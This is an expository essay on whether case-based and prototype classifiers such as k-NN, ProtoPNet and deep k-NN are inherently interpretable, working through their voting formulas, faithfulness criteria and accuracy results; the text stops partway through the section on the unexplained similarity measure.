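# Are case-based classifiers inherently interpretable?

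## How a case-based classifier reaches a decision

A case-based classifier is a program that labels a new input by comparing it with examples whose labels it already holds. Given a photograph of a bird, it finds the most similar stored photographs and returns the species that most of them show. The statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges described the first version in 1951. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with unlimited data, copying the label of the closest example errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. Since about 2007, researchers have attached the same rule to neural networks, partly because nobody can follow the millions of arithmetical steps behind a neural network's answer, whereas similar cases seem to explain the answer they lead to. Researchers call a model inherently interpretable when they intend its own computation to serve as its explanation,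 without a second model to explain it. Whether case-based classifiers fit that description depends on what they compute.

### Voting among neighbours

The basic method is k-nearest-neighbour classification, or k-NN. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, divide it into two stages: find the k stored cases closest to the new input (the query), then work out a label from theirs. Write $q$ for the query, $x_i$ for a stored case, $y_i$ for its label and $N_k(q)$ for the k nearest cases. In the plain version each neighbour counts once, so the vote for label $c$ is

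$$V(c)=\sum_{i\in N_k(q)} \mathbb{1}(y_i=c),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The label with the largest total wins. It often makes sense to give closer neighbours more weight, and Cunningham and Delany list two common ways of doing so, one using the inverse of the distance $d$ and one using an exponential:

$$V(c)=\sum_{i\in N_k(q)} \frac{\mathbb{1}(y_i=c)}{d(q,x_i)^p}, \qquad V(c)=\sum_{i\in N_k(q)} e^{-d(q,x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}(y_i=c).$$

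The exponent $p$ is normally 1, and larger values shrink the votes of distant neighbours further.

A small example makes this concrete. Put the query at (0, 0), store four cases, and set k = 3.

| Case | Position | Label | Distance | Plain vote | Inverse-distance vote | Exponential vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | A | 1.0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.368 |
| A2 | (1.2, 0) | A | 1.2 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.301 |
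| B1 | (0, 2) | B | 2.0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.135 |
| B2 | (0, 2.2) | B | 2.2 | – | – | – |

B2 is the fourth nearest case, so it has no vote. Label A wins by 2 to 1 when votes count equally, by 1.833 to 0.5 with inverse-distance weights, and by 0.669 to 0.135 with exponential weights. A reader can check these totals by hand. The second stage consists only of the three neighbours and the voting rule.

The cut-off at k is a choice. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) uses the analogy of an election in which every stored case votes for its own label, and methods differ only in how they weight the votes. Plain k-NN gives the k nearest cases equal weight and all the others zero. A kernel classifier sets each weight by a fixed function of distance, and some functions give every training case a nonzero weight.

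The first stage hides a larger choice, namely the distance. A standard family is the Minkowski distance,

$$d_p(q,x)=\Big(\sum_f |q_f-x_f|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which sums over the features $f$ and gives city-block distance for $p=1$ and ordinary straight-line distance for $p=2$. Cunningham and Delany show how much can hang on $p$ with three points. From (1, 1), the point (5, 1) lies at distance 4 whatever $p$ is. The point (4, 4) lies at distance 6 for $p=1$, 4.24 for $p=2$ and 3.78 for $p=3$. So at $p=3$ the nearest neighbour changes, although no point has moved. (The four cases in the table are immune to this, because each of them differs from the query in one coordinate only.)

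### Voting on embeddings

Distances of this kind work tolerably on a table of measurements but badly on photographs, where shifting the picture by a few pixels changes nearly every number. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2018) explains that, more generally, the data become sparse as the number of features grows, and closeness stops being useful. The usual remedy is an encoder, a neural network $f$ that turns each input into a much shorter list of numbers called its embedding. The classifier then looks for neighbours among the embeddings.

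*Cross-modal learning for plankton recognition* (2026) describes a case-based classifier that encodes labelled plankton samples as embeddings in a gallery, finds the gallery entries nearest to a new sample and takes a majority vote of their labels. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If every embedding has length 1, then $\|u-v\|^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$, so ranking by cosine similarity and ranking by straight-line distance give the same neighbours.

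In a weighted vote on embeddings, each neighbour's weight is often $\exp(s/T)$, where $s$ is its cosine similarity to the input and $T$, the temperature, is a number the designer picks. *Masked Swingers* (2026), a paper on training image encoders, uses this rule to test finished encoders, and starts its search for a good temperature with values between 0.005 and 0.5. Temperatures in that range can weight the same neighbours very differently. If two neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the first has about 1.2 times the weight of the second at $T=0.5$. At $T=0.005$ it has nearly 500 million times the weight, so the classifier in effect returns the label of the single nearest case.

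*Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) describes a plant-identification system that stores about 860,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. For each tile of a new photograph, the system retrieves the 20 nearest embeddings and turns their similarities into votes over 7,806 species. It then blends the result with the output of an ordinary neural classifier, so a display of the retrieved neighbours alone would leave out part of the reason for its answer.

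Where does the encoder come from? Before deep networks took over, researchers improved k-NN by learning the distance itself. Weinberger and Saul, for example, adjusted a distance so that each training case ended up close to cases with its own label and at least one unit away from the others. A second line of work kept the straight-line distance and trained an encoder instead. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that these are mathematically the same project, because one can always write

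$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|.$$

With any encoder $f$, this formula defines a distance between the original inputs. Conversely, the kind of distance that Weinberger and Saul learned corresponds to an encoder. That distance is $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^\top M(x_1-x_2)}$, where the matrix $M$ sets how heavily each feature and each combination of features counts. Factoring $M$ as $L^\top L$ gives $\|Lx_1-Lx_2\|$, which is the straight-line distance after applying the encoder $f(x)=Lx$.

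The second direction does not hold for every distance. If three points each lie 1 unit from a centre and 2 units from one another, no arrangement of points has these straight-line distances, since the centre would have to be the midpoint of all three pairs. This matters little here because the classifiers in dispute compute their distances from an encoder, so the equation holds for them by construction. Training the encoder therefore sets the distance and the list of neighbours. In the four-case example, the vote would work the same way whether the coordinates were two raw measurements or the output of a network with a hundred million parameters.

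The deep weighted averaging classifier of Card and colleagues builds this into the network from the start. An ordinary neural classifier passes its embedding through a final layer that turns it directly into a probability for each label. Card and colleagues remove that step and let the training cases vote:

$$P(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(y_i=c)\,w_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\big(-\|h-h_i\|^2/2\sigma\big),$$

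where $h$ and $h_i$ are the embeddings of the input and of training case $i$. All training cases take part. The constant $\sigma$ would normally need tuning, but they simply fix it at ½ and leave the encoder to adapt during training, which is a neat practical illustration of the equivalence above. Treat the positions in the four-case example as embeddings and this rule gives A a probability of about 96%, with B2 now contributing a little over 1%. Card and colleagues call the prediction mechanism far more transparent than the usual one, and concede that it remains hard to explain why the model weights the training cases as it does.

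Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for the training cases nearest to an input in the representation at every layer of a deep network, not only the last. They use the labels of those neighbours to estimate how well the training data support the prediction, and they offer the neighbours themselves as explanations that people can read.

### ProtoPNet step by step

Searching a whole training set is slow, and the nearest neighbour may be an unusual example of its class. Prototype methods avoid both problems, as Rudin and colleagues explain, by comparing the input with a smaller set of representative cases learned from the data. Comparing whole images is still awkward because a picture can resemble one stored image in one respect and a different image in another. Part-prototype networks therefore score how well patches of an image match stored patches, then add up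 the weighted scores. Most of the later argument concerns ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained to recognise 200 species of bird in *This Looks Like That*.

ProtoPNet's first component is a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image encoder. It turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patch embeddings, each a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The model also holds ten prototypes for every species, 2,000 in all, and each is a list of the same length as a patch embedding. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance between each of the 49 patch embeddings and every prototype, which makes 98,000 distances for one photograph.

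It then converts distance into similarity. For a patch embedding $z$ and a prototype $p_j$,

$$s(z,p_j)=\log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the match is exact. The score is close to 0 for distant pairs, about 0.7 at a squared distance of 1, and about 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01, so it rewards very close matches heavily. (Some later papers write the formula with plain distances in place of squared ones, among them Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. The ranking of patches stays the same but the scores do not.)

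For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a highest score of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. By the formula, these scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.02 and 0.31. The last stage receives 2,000 such scores, without the positions of the patches that produced them.

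That last stage is a weighted sum. The score for species $c$ is

$$\sum_j w_{cj}\,\max_z s(z,p_j),$$

and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores for all species into probabilities. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matches a head prototype of the right species with a score of 6.499 and the wing matches a wing prototype with 4.392. These two and the species' other prototype scores, each times its weight, go into the woodpecker total. It is the neighbour vote again, with prototypes as the voters and with learned weights added.

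The signs of those weights affect how the sum should be read. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own species and −0.5 for each of the others. A later stage of training adjusts the weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of part-prototype models, describes the final weights as constrained to be positive, but the penalty in the original design only discourages negative weights. Some evidence of the form "this is not a Brewer's sparrow, so it is more likely a clay-coloured one" can therefore remain, and a display that listed only the matches in favour would omit it.

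Training begins by adjusting the encoder and the prototypes together to minimise a sum of three terms. The first is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. The second is small when every training image has at least one patch near a prototype of its own species, and the third is small when all of an image's patches are far from the prototypes of other species. The labels therefore determine which patches end up near which prototypes, and Chen and colleagues gave the network no annotations of heads or wings.

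At this point a prototype is just a location in the embedding space, and no actual picture need correspond to it. So the next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z}\|z-p_j\|,$$

where $z$ ranges over all patches of all training images of that species. After projection the prototype *is* the embedding of a real patch, and the program can show the photograph it came from. Hoffmann and colleagues call this step crucial to the claim of interpretability, which seems right. Without it the "that" in "this looks like that" would have no picture.

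Moving the prototypes could make the classifier less accurate, but Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much the class scores can worsen. The bound assumes that the prototypes move only a short way relative to their distance from the image's patches, and that each prototype has weight 1 for its own species and 0 for the others. With $m'$ prototypes per class, the correct class's score for a correctly classified image then falls by at most $\Delta=m'\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, and no other class's score rises by more than $\Delta$. Here $\delta$, between 0 and 1, expresses how much movement the theorem allows. The prediction stays correct if the top two class scores are at least $2\Delta$ apart. With ten prototypes per class, that gap is about 14 to 16 points, whatever the value of $\delta$. This is large compared with individual similarity scores of 4 or 6, so the theorem is more useful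 for confident predictions than for close ones.

To produce each box that readers see on the photographs, the program stretches the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the picture, finds the pixels in the top 5% of the stretched map, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. The box is for the reader's benefit and does not affect the score.

### What a faithful explanation would be

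Chen and colleagues present ProtoPNet as an alternative to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model's decision afterwards. A saliency map, for example, colours each pixel by its estimated importance to a trained network's decision. Chen and colleagues object that such methods do not explain how the network decides, whereas ProtoPNet uses its comparisons to classify.

The relevant property is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to produce a reason for each of a classifier's decisions. The reasons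 may sound excellent, but nothing ties them to what the classifier did. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Pairs of similar-looking photographs call for some caution, since they can be convincing whether or not the resemblance a person sees is the one the network measured.

Checking faithfulness is harder than defining it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the usual reason: nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers fall back on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of the property. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three well-known proxies can flatly contradict one another. All three apply to explanations that rate the importance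 of the input's features:

- Infidelity measures how badly the ratings predict the change in the model's score when someone alters the input. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the top-rated features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when someone removes the top-rated features. Higher is better.

The proof is a single constructed model with four on-off features that scores 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Shanklin and colleagues then compare three sets of feature ratings, treating the two highest-rated features in each set as the top ones.

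| Ratings of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different set of ratings does best on each measure. The first set predicts every single-feature change perfectly, but the model scores only 1 out of 20 when given just the two features with the highest ratings in that set. Measurement error can't explain this, because every number in the table is exact.

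Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight such measures and sort them into three families. The first tests whether the ratings match observed changes in the score, the second whether altering the important features changes the score, and the third whether the important features can maintain the score without the rest. They argue that this kind of explanation is ambiguous. A list of important features might mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone chooses between the two.

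They restrict the analysis to explanations in terms of input features and do not discuss explanations by example. But the same gap opens there, arguably wider. Someone who shows a row of neighbours or prototypes as the explanation of a decision may be making any of five claims:

- The vote claim: the model computes its output from the cases and scores shown, by the rule shown.
- The sufficiency claim: the cases shown are enough by themselves to fix the prediction.
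- The location claim: the highlighted region is the part of the input that produced the similarity score.
- The meaning claim: the model finds two cases similar for the reason a person sees in them.
- The influence claim: the cases shown are the ones that shaped the model during training.

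## The case for calling these models inherently interpretable

Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who helped design ProtoPNet, is also a leading critic of post-hoc explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. She also suggests a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would ban black boxes when an interpretable model performs equally well. Whether case-based classifiers count as interpretable would then affect which models could legally be used for those decisions.

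### What is wrong with explaining a black box

Rudin's argument starts with post-hoc explanations, which are usually simpler models that imitate a black box. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box, so an imitation that people keep alongside it must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which 10%.

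This argument is a bit quick, because an account of one decision can leave out most of a model and still be accurate about what it covers. Rudin's next objection, that a second model can reproduce the first one's outputs by a quite different method, is more serious. The example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is a trade secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal record correlate with race in such data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a formula that does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race.

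Even an accurate explanation can leave out important information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

Rudin and colleagues make the same point with three estate agents pricing a house. The black-box agent names a price and stops. The saliency agent adds that the price comes from the roof and the backyard. The interpretable agent brings out comparable properties, explains how their roofs and backyards compare with this one's, and shows how the comparisons lead to the price. Most people would rather deal with the third agent, who stands for the case-based classifier. (How the agent decided which houses were comparable is another matter, and critics go straight for it.)

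They therefore see no need to apply SHAP or LIME, two popular tools that estimate how much each input feature contributed to a black box's prediction, to case-based networks. A case-based network already shows which part of an image it uses and which training image it compares that part with.

Rudin answers the obvious objection, that black boxes are more accurate, by pointing to the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. Rudin argues that this set is often large because data are finite, and that a large set of varied models probably contains some that people can understand, though finding them can be hard. In one strong example, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

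Rudin and colleagues say that an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to. Suppose a part-prototype network for mammograms has learned a scrap of text as a prototype, such as a patient number left on the film. A doctor who sees that prototype has a good reason to distrust the model, one that an accuracy figure would not have supplied. Repairing the model is harder, because deleting the prototype can leave one class with fewer prototypes than another, and Rudin and colleagues list how to replace prototypes systematically among the open problems.

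### Fully and partially interpretable models

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen for the field in question, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the training problem as

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\cdot\mathrm{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{InterpretabilityConstraint}(f),$$

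where $f$ is the model, the $z_i$ are the $n$ training examples, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a lower penalty. For a table of patient data the penalty might be the number of rules. For photographs, counting the pixels a model uses would be silly, so Rudin looks instead at how experts explain a visual judgement to one another: they point to parts of the picture and say why those parts matter. ProtoPNet fits the scheme well. Its projection step is a constraint (every prototype must be a real patch), and the training terms that arrange patches around prototypes act as penalties.

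The definition is fairly easy to meet. A constraint can make predictions easier to understand without making the explanation accurate, as Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness would suggest. Rudin also writes that interpretable models supply explanations "faithful to what the model actually computes". That claim needs separate support, because meeting the definition doesn't show that a model's explanations are faithful.

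Rudin and colleagues also separate fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. The three-rule model is fully interpretable, since anyone can run it in their head. Plain k-NN is too when it uses a small table of meaningful measurements, like the four-case example in the previous section, where a reader can compute both the distances and the votes.

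A deep case-based classifier is only partially interpretable by this standard. Anyone can check ProtoPNet's final weighted sum by hand, but not the similarity scores that go into it, because those come from an encoder with millions of parameters. Rudin and colleagues accept that people may not understand how the network computes features from an image, but reply that people can still check a match by eye. They often prefer fully interpretable models, mainly for tabular data. For photographs, they recommend case-based networks or networks whose internal units each stand for a nameable concept.

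The same architecture can be inherently interpretable in one use and not in another. One example is NN-kNN, which Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025) tested in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* on an artificial table with two columns, $x$ and $y$. Only $x$ matters when $x$ is below 100, and only $y$ matters otherwise. NN-kNN learned one set of feature weights that ignores $x$ and another that ignores $y$, so a person can read the rule off the model. It was about 93% accurate, against 67% for an ordinary neural network. But for photographs, Ye and colleagues put an encoder in front of the model, so the weights apply to 128 unnamed numbers.

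### What the model builders claimed

The first network of this kind from Rudin's group came before ProtoPNet and compared whole images. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) say its explanations are "loyal to what the network actually computes". An encoder compresses a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit into an embedding of 40 numbers, and the network measures the squared distance from this embedding to each of 15 prototypes. A layer of learned weights turns the 15 distances into scores for the ten digits. A decoder turns embeddings back into images, so a reader can see what each prototype looks like.

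Training minimises

$$E+\lambda R+\lambda_1 R_1+\lambda_2 R_2,$$

$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\min_i\|p_j-f(x_i)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_j\|f(x_i)-p_j\|^2.$$

Here $E$ penalises wrong labels, $R$ penalises poor reconstructions by the decoder, and the $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. $R_1$ pulls each of the $m$ prototypes towards some training example, and $R_2$ pulls each training example towards some prototype. Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing $R_1$ and $R_2$ on car pictures. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars, and without $R_2$, some of them became near-copies of one another.

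The network classifies digits partly by elimination. Nearly every prototype has a large negative weight for the digit it resembles, so an image far from the prototypes of 8 gets a much lower score for 8. A picture of a 6 is classified as a 6 mostly because the scores for the other nine digits are reduced more. One prototype looks like a 2, but its weight is −2.69 for 2, −4.14 for 8 and −4.82 for 7, so distance from it counts most against 7. Someone who saw only the picture would misjudge what the prototype does, but Li and colleagues print the weights as well, and the two together show its effect correctly. In their conclusion they claim less than in their abstract, saying that the model lets people "partially trace" the path to a classification.

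Papernot and McDaniel, in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, took a network that somebody had already trained in the ordinary way and changed how it makes predictions. Their layer-by-layer search returns 75 neighbours per layer, and the method counts those that disagree with each candidate label $j$. This count, summed over layers, is the nonconformity $\alpha(x,j)$. The method then compares it with a set $A$ of nonconformity values from held-out examples, each scored with its true label:

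$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

The label with the largest $p_j$ wins. That largest value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second largest is its confidence.

Suppose a network has three layers, giving 225 neighbours in total, of which 200 are pandas, 15 are buses and 10 are other things. The nonconformity is 25 for "panda" and 210 for "bus". Suppose also that, of 750 held-out examples, 600 have a nonconformity of at least 25 and 15 have one of at least 210. Then "panda" scores 600/750 = 0.80 and "bus" scores 15/750 = 0.02. The answer is "panda", with a credibility of 0.80 and, if no other label scores higher than "bus", a confidence of 0.98.

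Credibility is useful because it can be low for every label at once. When Papernot and McDaniel gave pictures of letters to a network trained on digits, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's average softmax probability for its top digit was 33%. They also call the method "more interpretable by design", because people can inspect the neighbours.

Papernot and McDaniel's demonstration of interpretability is weaker than their method. They took a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard image network labels "basketball", and retrieved the ten nearest training images from the predicted class. Seven showed black basketball players and three showed white ones, most with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the neighbours became white tennis players on grass. They conjecture, plausibly, that the ball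 had contributed to the first label alongside skin colour. But in this example the neighbours are a post-hoc explanation, because the image network produced both labels without them. The search was also confined to the predicted class, so every neighbour was bound to have the predicted label.

Ye and colleagues make that contrast explicit. Some methods retrieve similar cases after a network has made its prediction, they write, whereas in NN-kNN the activated cases "directly lead to the prediction". NN-kNN has no fixed number of neighbours. Each stored case $c$ has its own reach $b_c$ and its own feature weights $w_{cj}$, and its activation is

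$$a_c=\sigma^*\Big(b_c-\sum_j w_{cj}\,\delta_j(q,c)\Big),$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between query and case on feature $j$, and $\sigma^*$ is a steep curve that rises from about 0 to 1. A case within reach of the query activates, and one outside its reach contributes almost nothing. Each activation, times a learned weight for the case, counts towards the case's label. To save computing time, the model compares each query with a sample of the stored cases, often 500.

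The sample explanations show how a true statement about the vote can mislead. One task is to grade sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. For "I loved looking at this movie", NN-kNN correctly answers "positive". Ye and colleagues display two activated cases beside it, one labelled "very positive" (activation 0.47) and one labelled "negative" (0.17), neither of which has the predicted label. In another of their three examples, the model answers "neutral" and the displayed cases are a negative and a positive review. The full set of activated cases produces the answer, but a reader who trusted the displayed pair would expect a different one. Ye and colleagues also mention that, for images, the most activated cases sometimes belong to the wrong class even though the prediction is right. They leave a formal evaluation of interpretability to future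 work.

Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, apply a neighbour vote to graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. They train a graph neural network as usual, discard its final layer, and retrieve the 50 training graphs whose embeddings are nearest to the new one. They then look for the non-negative mixture of these neighbours that best reconstructs the new graph:

$$\min_{\theta\ge 0}\ 1-2\,\theta^\top k+\theta^\top K\theta,$$

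where $k$ lists each neighbour's similarity to the new graph and $K$ lists the neighbours' similarities to one another. The entries of $\theta$, rescaled to add up to 1, are the votes.

This rule drops redundant neighbours. Suppose two neighbours have similarities to the query of 0.9 and 0.8. If their similarity to each other is 0.95, the second gets a vote of zero. If it is 0.5, they get about 59% and 41% of the vote. The list of voters is therefore short, and Bolević and colleagues describe it as a transparent explanation by example. The list can leave out a graph that is very similar to the query.

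### What the switch costs in accuracy

Advocates need these models to be about as accurate as the networks they replace, and by and large they are.

| Work | Task | Ordinary network | Case-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 99.23% | 99.22% |
| Li and colleagues | Viewing angle of cars | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* | House numbers | 90.6% | 90.9% |
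| *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* | Traffic signs | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Birds, VGG-19 encoder | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Birds, ResNet-152 encoder | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Film reviews, five grades | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| Bolević and colleagues | Molecules, best checkpoint | 77.9% | 82.7% |

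The rows from 2017 and 2018 concern small images and networks that were soon out of date. Among the newer rows, Ye and colleagues' baseline for photographs has just two convolutional layers, so NN-kNN has matched only a weak classifier there. Bolević and colleagues got their gain from the version of the network that had done best on validation data. With the version saved at the end of training, the neighbour vote generally did worse than the layer it replaced. The table therefore supports a narrower claim, that replacing the final layer of a given network with a comparison to cases does little harm to its performance.

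Ye and colleagues also report that plain k-NN applied directly to pixels classifies 33.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Applying the same voting rule to embeddings from the trained baseline network raises accuracy to 64.7%, against 68.9% for the network itself. The encoder therefore accounts for about 31 of the 35 percentage points between pixel k-NN and the network. This suggests that the vote can replace the final layer with little loss of accuracy because the encoder has already mostly separated the classes.

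### Five claims under one label

All these model builders make the vote claim. Chen and colleagues say that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification", and Rudin calls them "the actual computations of the model". The case against post-hoc explanation supports this claim better than any of the others. When the model computes its answer from the comparisons, there is no second model that could disagree with the first, so the COMPAS mistake can't arise at the voting stage. But a model's reliance on prototypes establishes only that they take part in the calculation. It is tempting to infer more, as Ye and colleagues do when they write that the decisions of Li and colleagues' network can be interpreted through its prototypes *because* it relies on them to classify.

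The sufficiency claim mostly comes from the way people display the cases. Bolević and colleagues come closest to asserting it, since they say that only the neighbours with non-zero weights influence the outcome. Given the embeddings, a full list of those neighbours and their weights does determine the answer. Other displays show only part of the calculation. Rudin illustrates ProtoPNet with a sparrow and four matching prototypes, with a caption stating that similarities to the prototypes determine the label. The full set of similarities does determine it, but a reader who sees four pictures will probably take them for the whole reason, although the model has ten prototypes for that species alone. Rudin's own dilemma applies here, because a display that leaves out part of the calculation is a simplified account of the model, even if every number in it is real.

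Chen and colleagues make the location claim when they say that the stretched map of scores identifies the part of the image most similar to the prototype. Rudin and colleagues repeat it when they explain why such networks don't need SHAP. The claim doesn't apply to the work of Li and colleagues, Papernot and McDaniel, or Ye and colleagues, whose models compare whole inputs and highlight no region.

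Researchers differ in how confidently they say what a prototype means. Chen and colleagues, the boldest, infer from a high score that the image contains a patch with a similar concept to the prototype's. They report that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one meaning, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. (The exceptions are usually patches of background, which they prune.) Li and colleagues also infer meaning from pictures. Their decoded car prototypes all had the same average colour, so they concluded that the network had learned to treat colour as unimportant for determining a car's angle. Rudin is more careful, writing that a prototype "seems to be" comparing the birds' heads. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which Chen and Rudin co-authored, gives each prototype several example patches so that people can more easily tell what the patches have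 in common, such as a shade of blue. The extra patches would be unnecessary if one patch always made the meaning clear.

Readers claim more for these models than most of the authors do. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, cite ProtoPNet and imagine a survival model whose explanation to a doctor is that a patient resembles one earlier patient who died soon and another who lived somewhat longer. They say that such examples let clinicians see tangible evidence for the risk estimate. A doctor would naturally take "resembles" to mean a medical likeness, such as a similar tumour stage or disease progression, but the voting rule doesn't guarantee one.

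Papernot and McDaniel come closest to making the influence claim. They say that neighbours help show how training data produce a model's biases, and they suggest adding or removing training examples accordingly. Bolević and colleagues use "the most influential training samples" to mean those with the most influence on the vote for one new graph. The phrase would be wrong, or at least unproven, as a claim about training, because every graph in the training set helped set the encoder's weights, including those that get no vote.

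## The objection that the similarity measure is itself unexplained

Critics accept that the votes produce the answer. Their complaint is that nobody can say why the voting cases counted as similar in the first place. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that explanations by similar cases are meaningful only if the notion of similarity behind them is. Set out as an argument, the objection runs like this:

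1. A case-based classifier's output depends only on the labels of its stored cases, its voting rule, and how similar the input is to each stored case.
2. If the cases, labels and rule stay the same, a different similarity measure can still give a different output.
3. In a deep case-based classifier, the similarities come from an encoder that nobody understands.
4. A model is inherently interpretable only if people can understand every step that can settle its output.
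5. Therefore deep case-based classifiers are not inherently interpretable.

In a part-prototype network, the stored cases are the prototypes, and the voting rule includes their weights. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender has to reject at least one.

### Stretching one axis

Premise 1 restates the vote claim, so advocates can hardly reject it. The four-case example is enough to establish premise 2. We keep the query at (0, 0), keep the cases, their labels and k = 3, and multiply every first coordinate by 3.

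| Case | Label | Old distance | New distance | Plain vote | Inverse-distance vote | Exponential vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.135 |
| B2 | B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.455 | 0.111 |
| A1 | A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.050 |
| A2 | A | 1.2 | 3.6 | – | – | – |

B now wins the plain vote by 2 to 1, whereas A won it by that margin before. B also wins under both weighted rules, by 0.955 to 0.333 and by 0.246 to 0.050. Stretching the first coordinate by any factor above about 1.83 gives B the plain vote, because B2 then replaces A2 among the nearest three. If that coordinate is a length in yards, recording it in feet is enough to change the answer.

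The measure can therefore decide the outcome, but that alone doesn't make it opaque. Stretching the first feature is a very simple encoder, $f(x_1,x_2)=(3x_1,x_2)$, and anyone can see the 3 and ask what justifies it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, lists k-NN among the transparent models, with its transparency depending on the features, the number of neighbours and the distance function. If the features or the distance function are complex, the survey counts only the algorithm's operations as transparent. People would then know little more than that the classifier finds neighbours and counts their labels.

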